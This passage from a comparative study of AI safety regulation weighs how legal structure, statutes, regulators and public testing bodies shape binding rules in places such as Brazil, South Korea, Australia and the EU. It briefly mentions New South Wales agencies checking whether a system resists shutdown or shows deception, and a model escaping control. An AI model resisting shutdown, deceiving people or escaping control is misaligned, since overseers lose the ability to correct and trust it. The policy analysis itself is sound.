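| Without one | 9 | 3 | 0 |

#### Federal or unitary state

Whether a jurisdiction is a federation does not predict how many binding provisions it has. Brazil and Switzerland are both federations, but Brazil has more binding provisions than any jurisdiction except the EU, while Switzerland has none. Unitary states, including the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Chile, vary just as much.

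Legal structure does affect who drafts safeguards. New South Wales supplied 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, and its agencies must ask whether a system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception. Australia's main national AI text is only advisory. As in the United States, a state government imposed requirements that the national government had not, but those in New South Wales bind the state's own agencies rather than developers.

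#### One statute or many

A general AI statute is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding developers. Both jurisdictions that bind developers have one, but so do Japan and Peru. Park describes Japan's as a law that promotes AI through guidance instead of penalties, and Peru's binding provisions in the dataset come from its criminal law. California, New York and Illinois bind frontier developers through narrow statutes.

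Countries that rely on several narrow laws tend to regulate particular uses of AI. Brazil's rules cover crime, courts and elections, and Britain's are in its online safety and criminal laws. The number of statutes therefore predicts whom the law binds better than it predicts whether a country has binding law.

Legal structure poorly predicts which bills a country will draft. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted general bills that would bind developers, but none has become law. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its current form. One said that academics, companies and campaigners had all opposed it at public hearings.

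#### A frontier developer at home

Schwab and colleagues chose only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so their data cannot directly show what difference having one makes. They note that countries with smaller AI industries have drafted some of the most demanding bills, while Japan and Singapore prefer voluntary tools. This fits the view that governments regulate valuable companies lightly.

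South Korea does not fit, because it ranks fourth among the nineteen countries on the study's index of national weight in AI and still passed a binding law. South Africa ranks near the bottom but had no relevant rule or bill. The index is also a rough measure of industry, since it includes military spending and diplomatic influence.

The two countries with frontier developers, the United States and China, differ in who wrote their safety documents. American companies wrote their own safety frameworks, whereas state-backed bodies wrote China's main texts. Having a domestic frontier developer therefore makes it possible for companies to write these documents, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

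#### Existing regulators

The reach of existing regulators best predicts where rules are binding. Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Kingdom bind people and companies that courts, police or sector regulators already dealt with. Non-binding texts also carry more weight when a supervisor issues them. Five financial texts contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable soft law, meaning guidance from a body with power to act against those who ignore it.

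But this predictor does not show whether a government will act. Chile, Nigeria and South Africa also have courts and regulators, yet none had a relevant AI rule in force. South Korea is a different kind of exception because it wrote new duties for developers instead of relying only on old ones.

Legal powers created for other purposes work badly for catastrophic risk. A duty to report data breaches or suspicious payments does not apply when a model escapes control without causing either. Of 97 provisions in laws and guidance for particular sectors, only four involve examining a general-purpose model itself, and none of those is enforceable. This fits the mandate explanation well. It also explains why some safeguards are drafted but not binding, since a ministry can write about loss of control without having any power over the company that built the model.

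#### A public testing body

Jurisdictions with a public testing body are more likely to have some binding AI law, but the testing body may not be the cause. A government that takes AI seriously may both fund a testing body and pass laws. Brazil has 18 binding provisions without a testing body, while Japan has a testing body and no binding provisions.

Testing bodies have more influence over how methods are drafted. Only the EU's code and the British institute's testing plan call for "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Singapore's toolkit names specific technical attacks to test for. Public experts can learn enough to write tests, as the knowledge explanation would predict.

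Of the eleven jurisdictions with a testing body, only the EU has one with the legal power to act on its findings. Of the other ten, South Korea comes closest to combining testing and enforcement because, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the same minister is responsible for the AI Safety Institute and for enforcing the Act.

### Comparisons the data cannot make

Neither dataset can show how often developers draft catastrophic-risk safeguards. Schwab and colleagues exclude voluntary company commitments, so public bodies wrote nearly everything in their dataset. The World Internet Conference includes company reports and promises but combines them with government action in a single grade. A proper test would compare companies' own frameworks with the public rules in each country.

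Only two jurisdictions in the larger study, the EU and South Korea, bind model developers, and they are not independent cases because South Korea modelled its law on the EU's. The study's categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps make Europe look the most complete. With so few cases, the effect of a general statute cannot be separated from the effects of other things the two have in common, such as a public testing body.

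The most useful missing case is a place with a frontier developer, a general AI statute and a well-staffed regulator. The United States and China have frontier developers but no such statute, and the EU has the statute but no frontier developer. France could partly fit if Mistral trained a model above 10^26 operations, because the EU would then have to apply its rules to a frontier company of its own.
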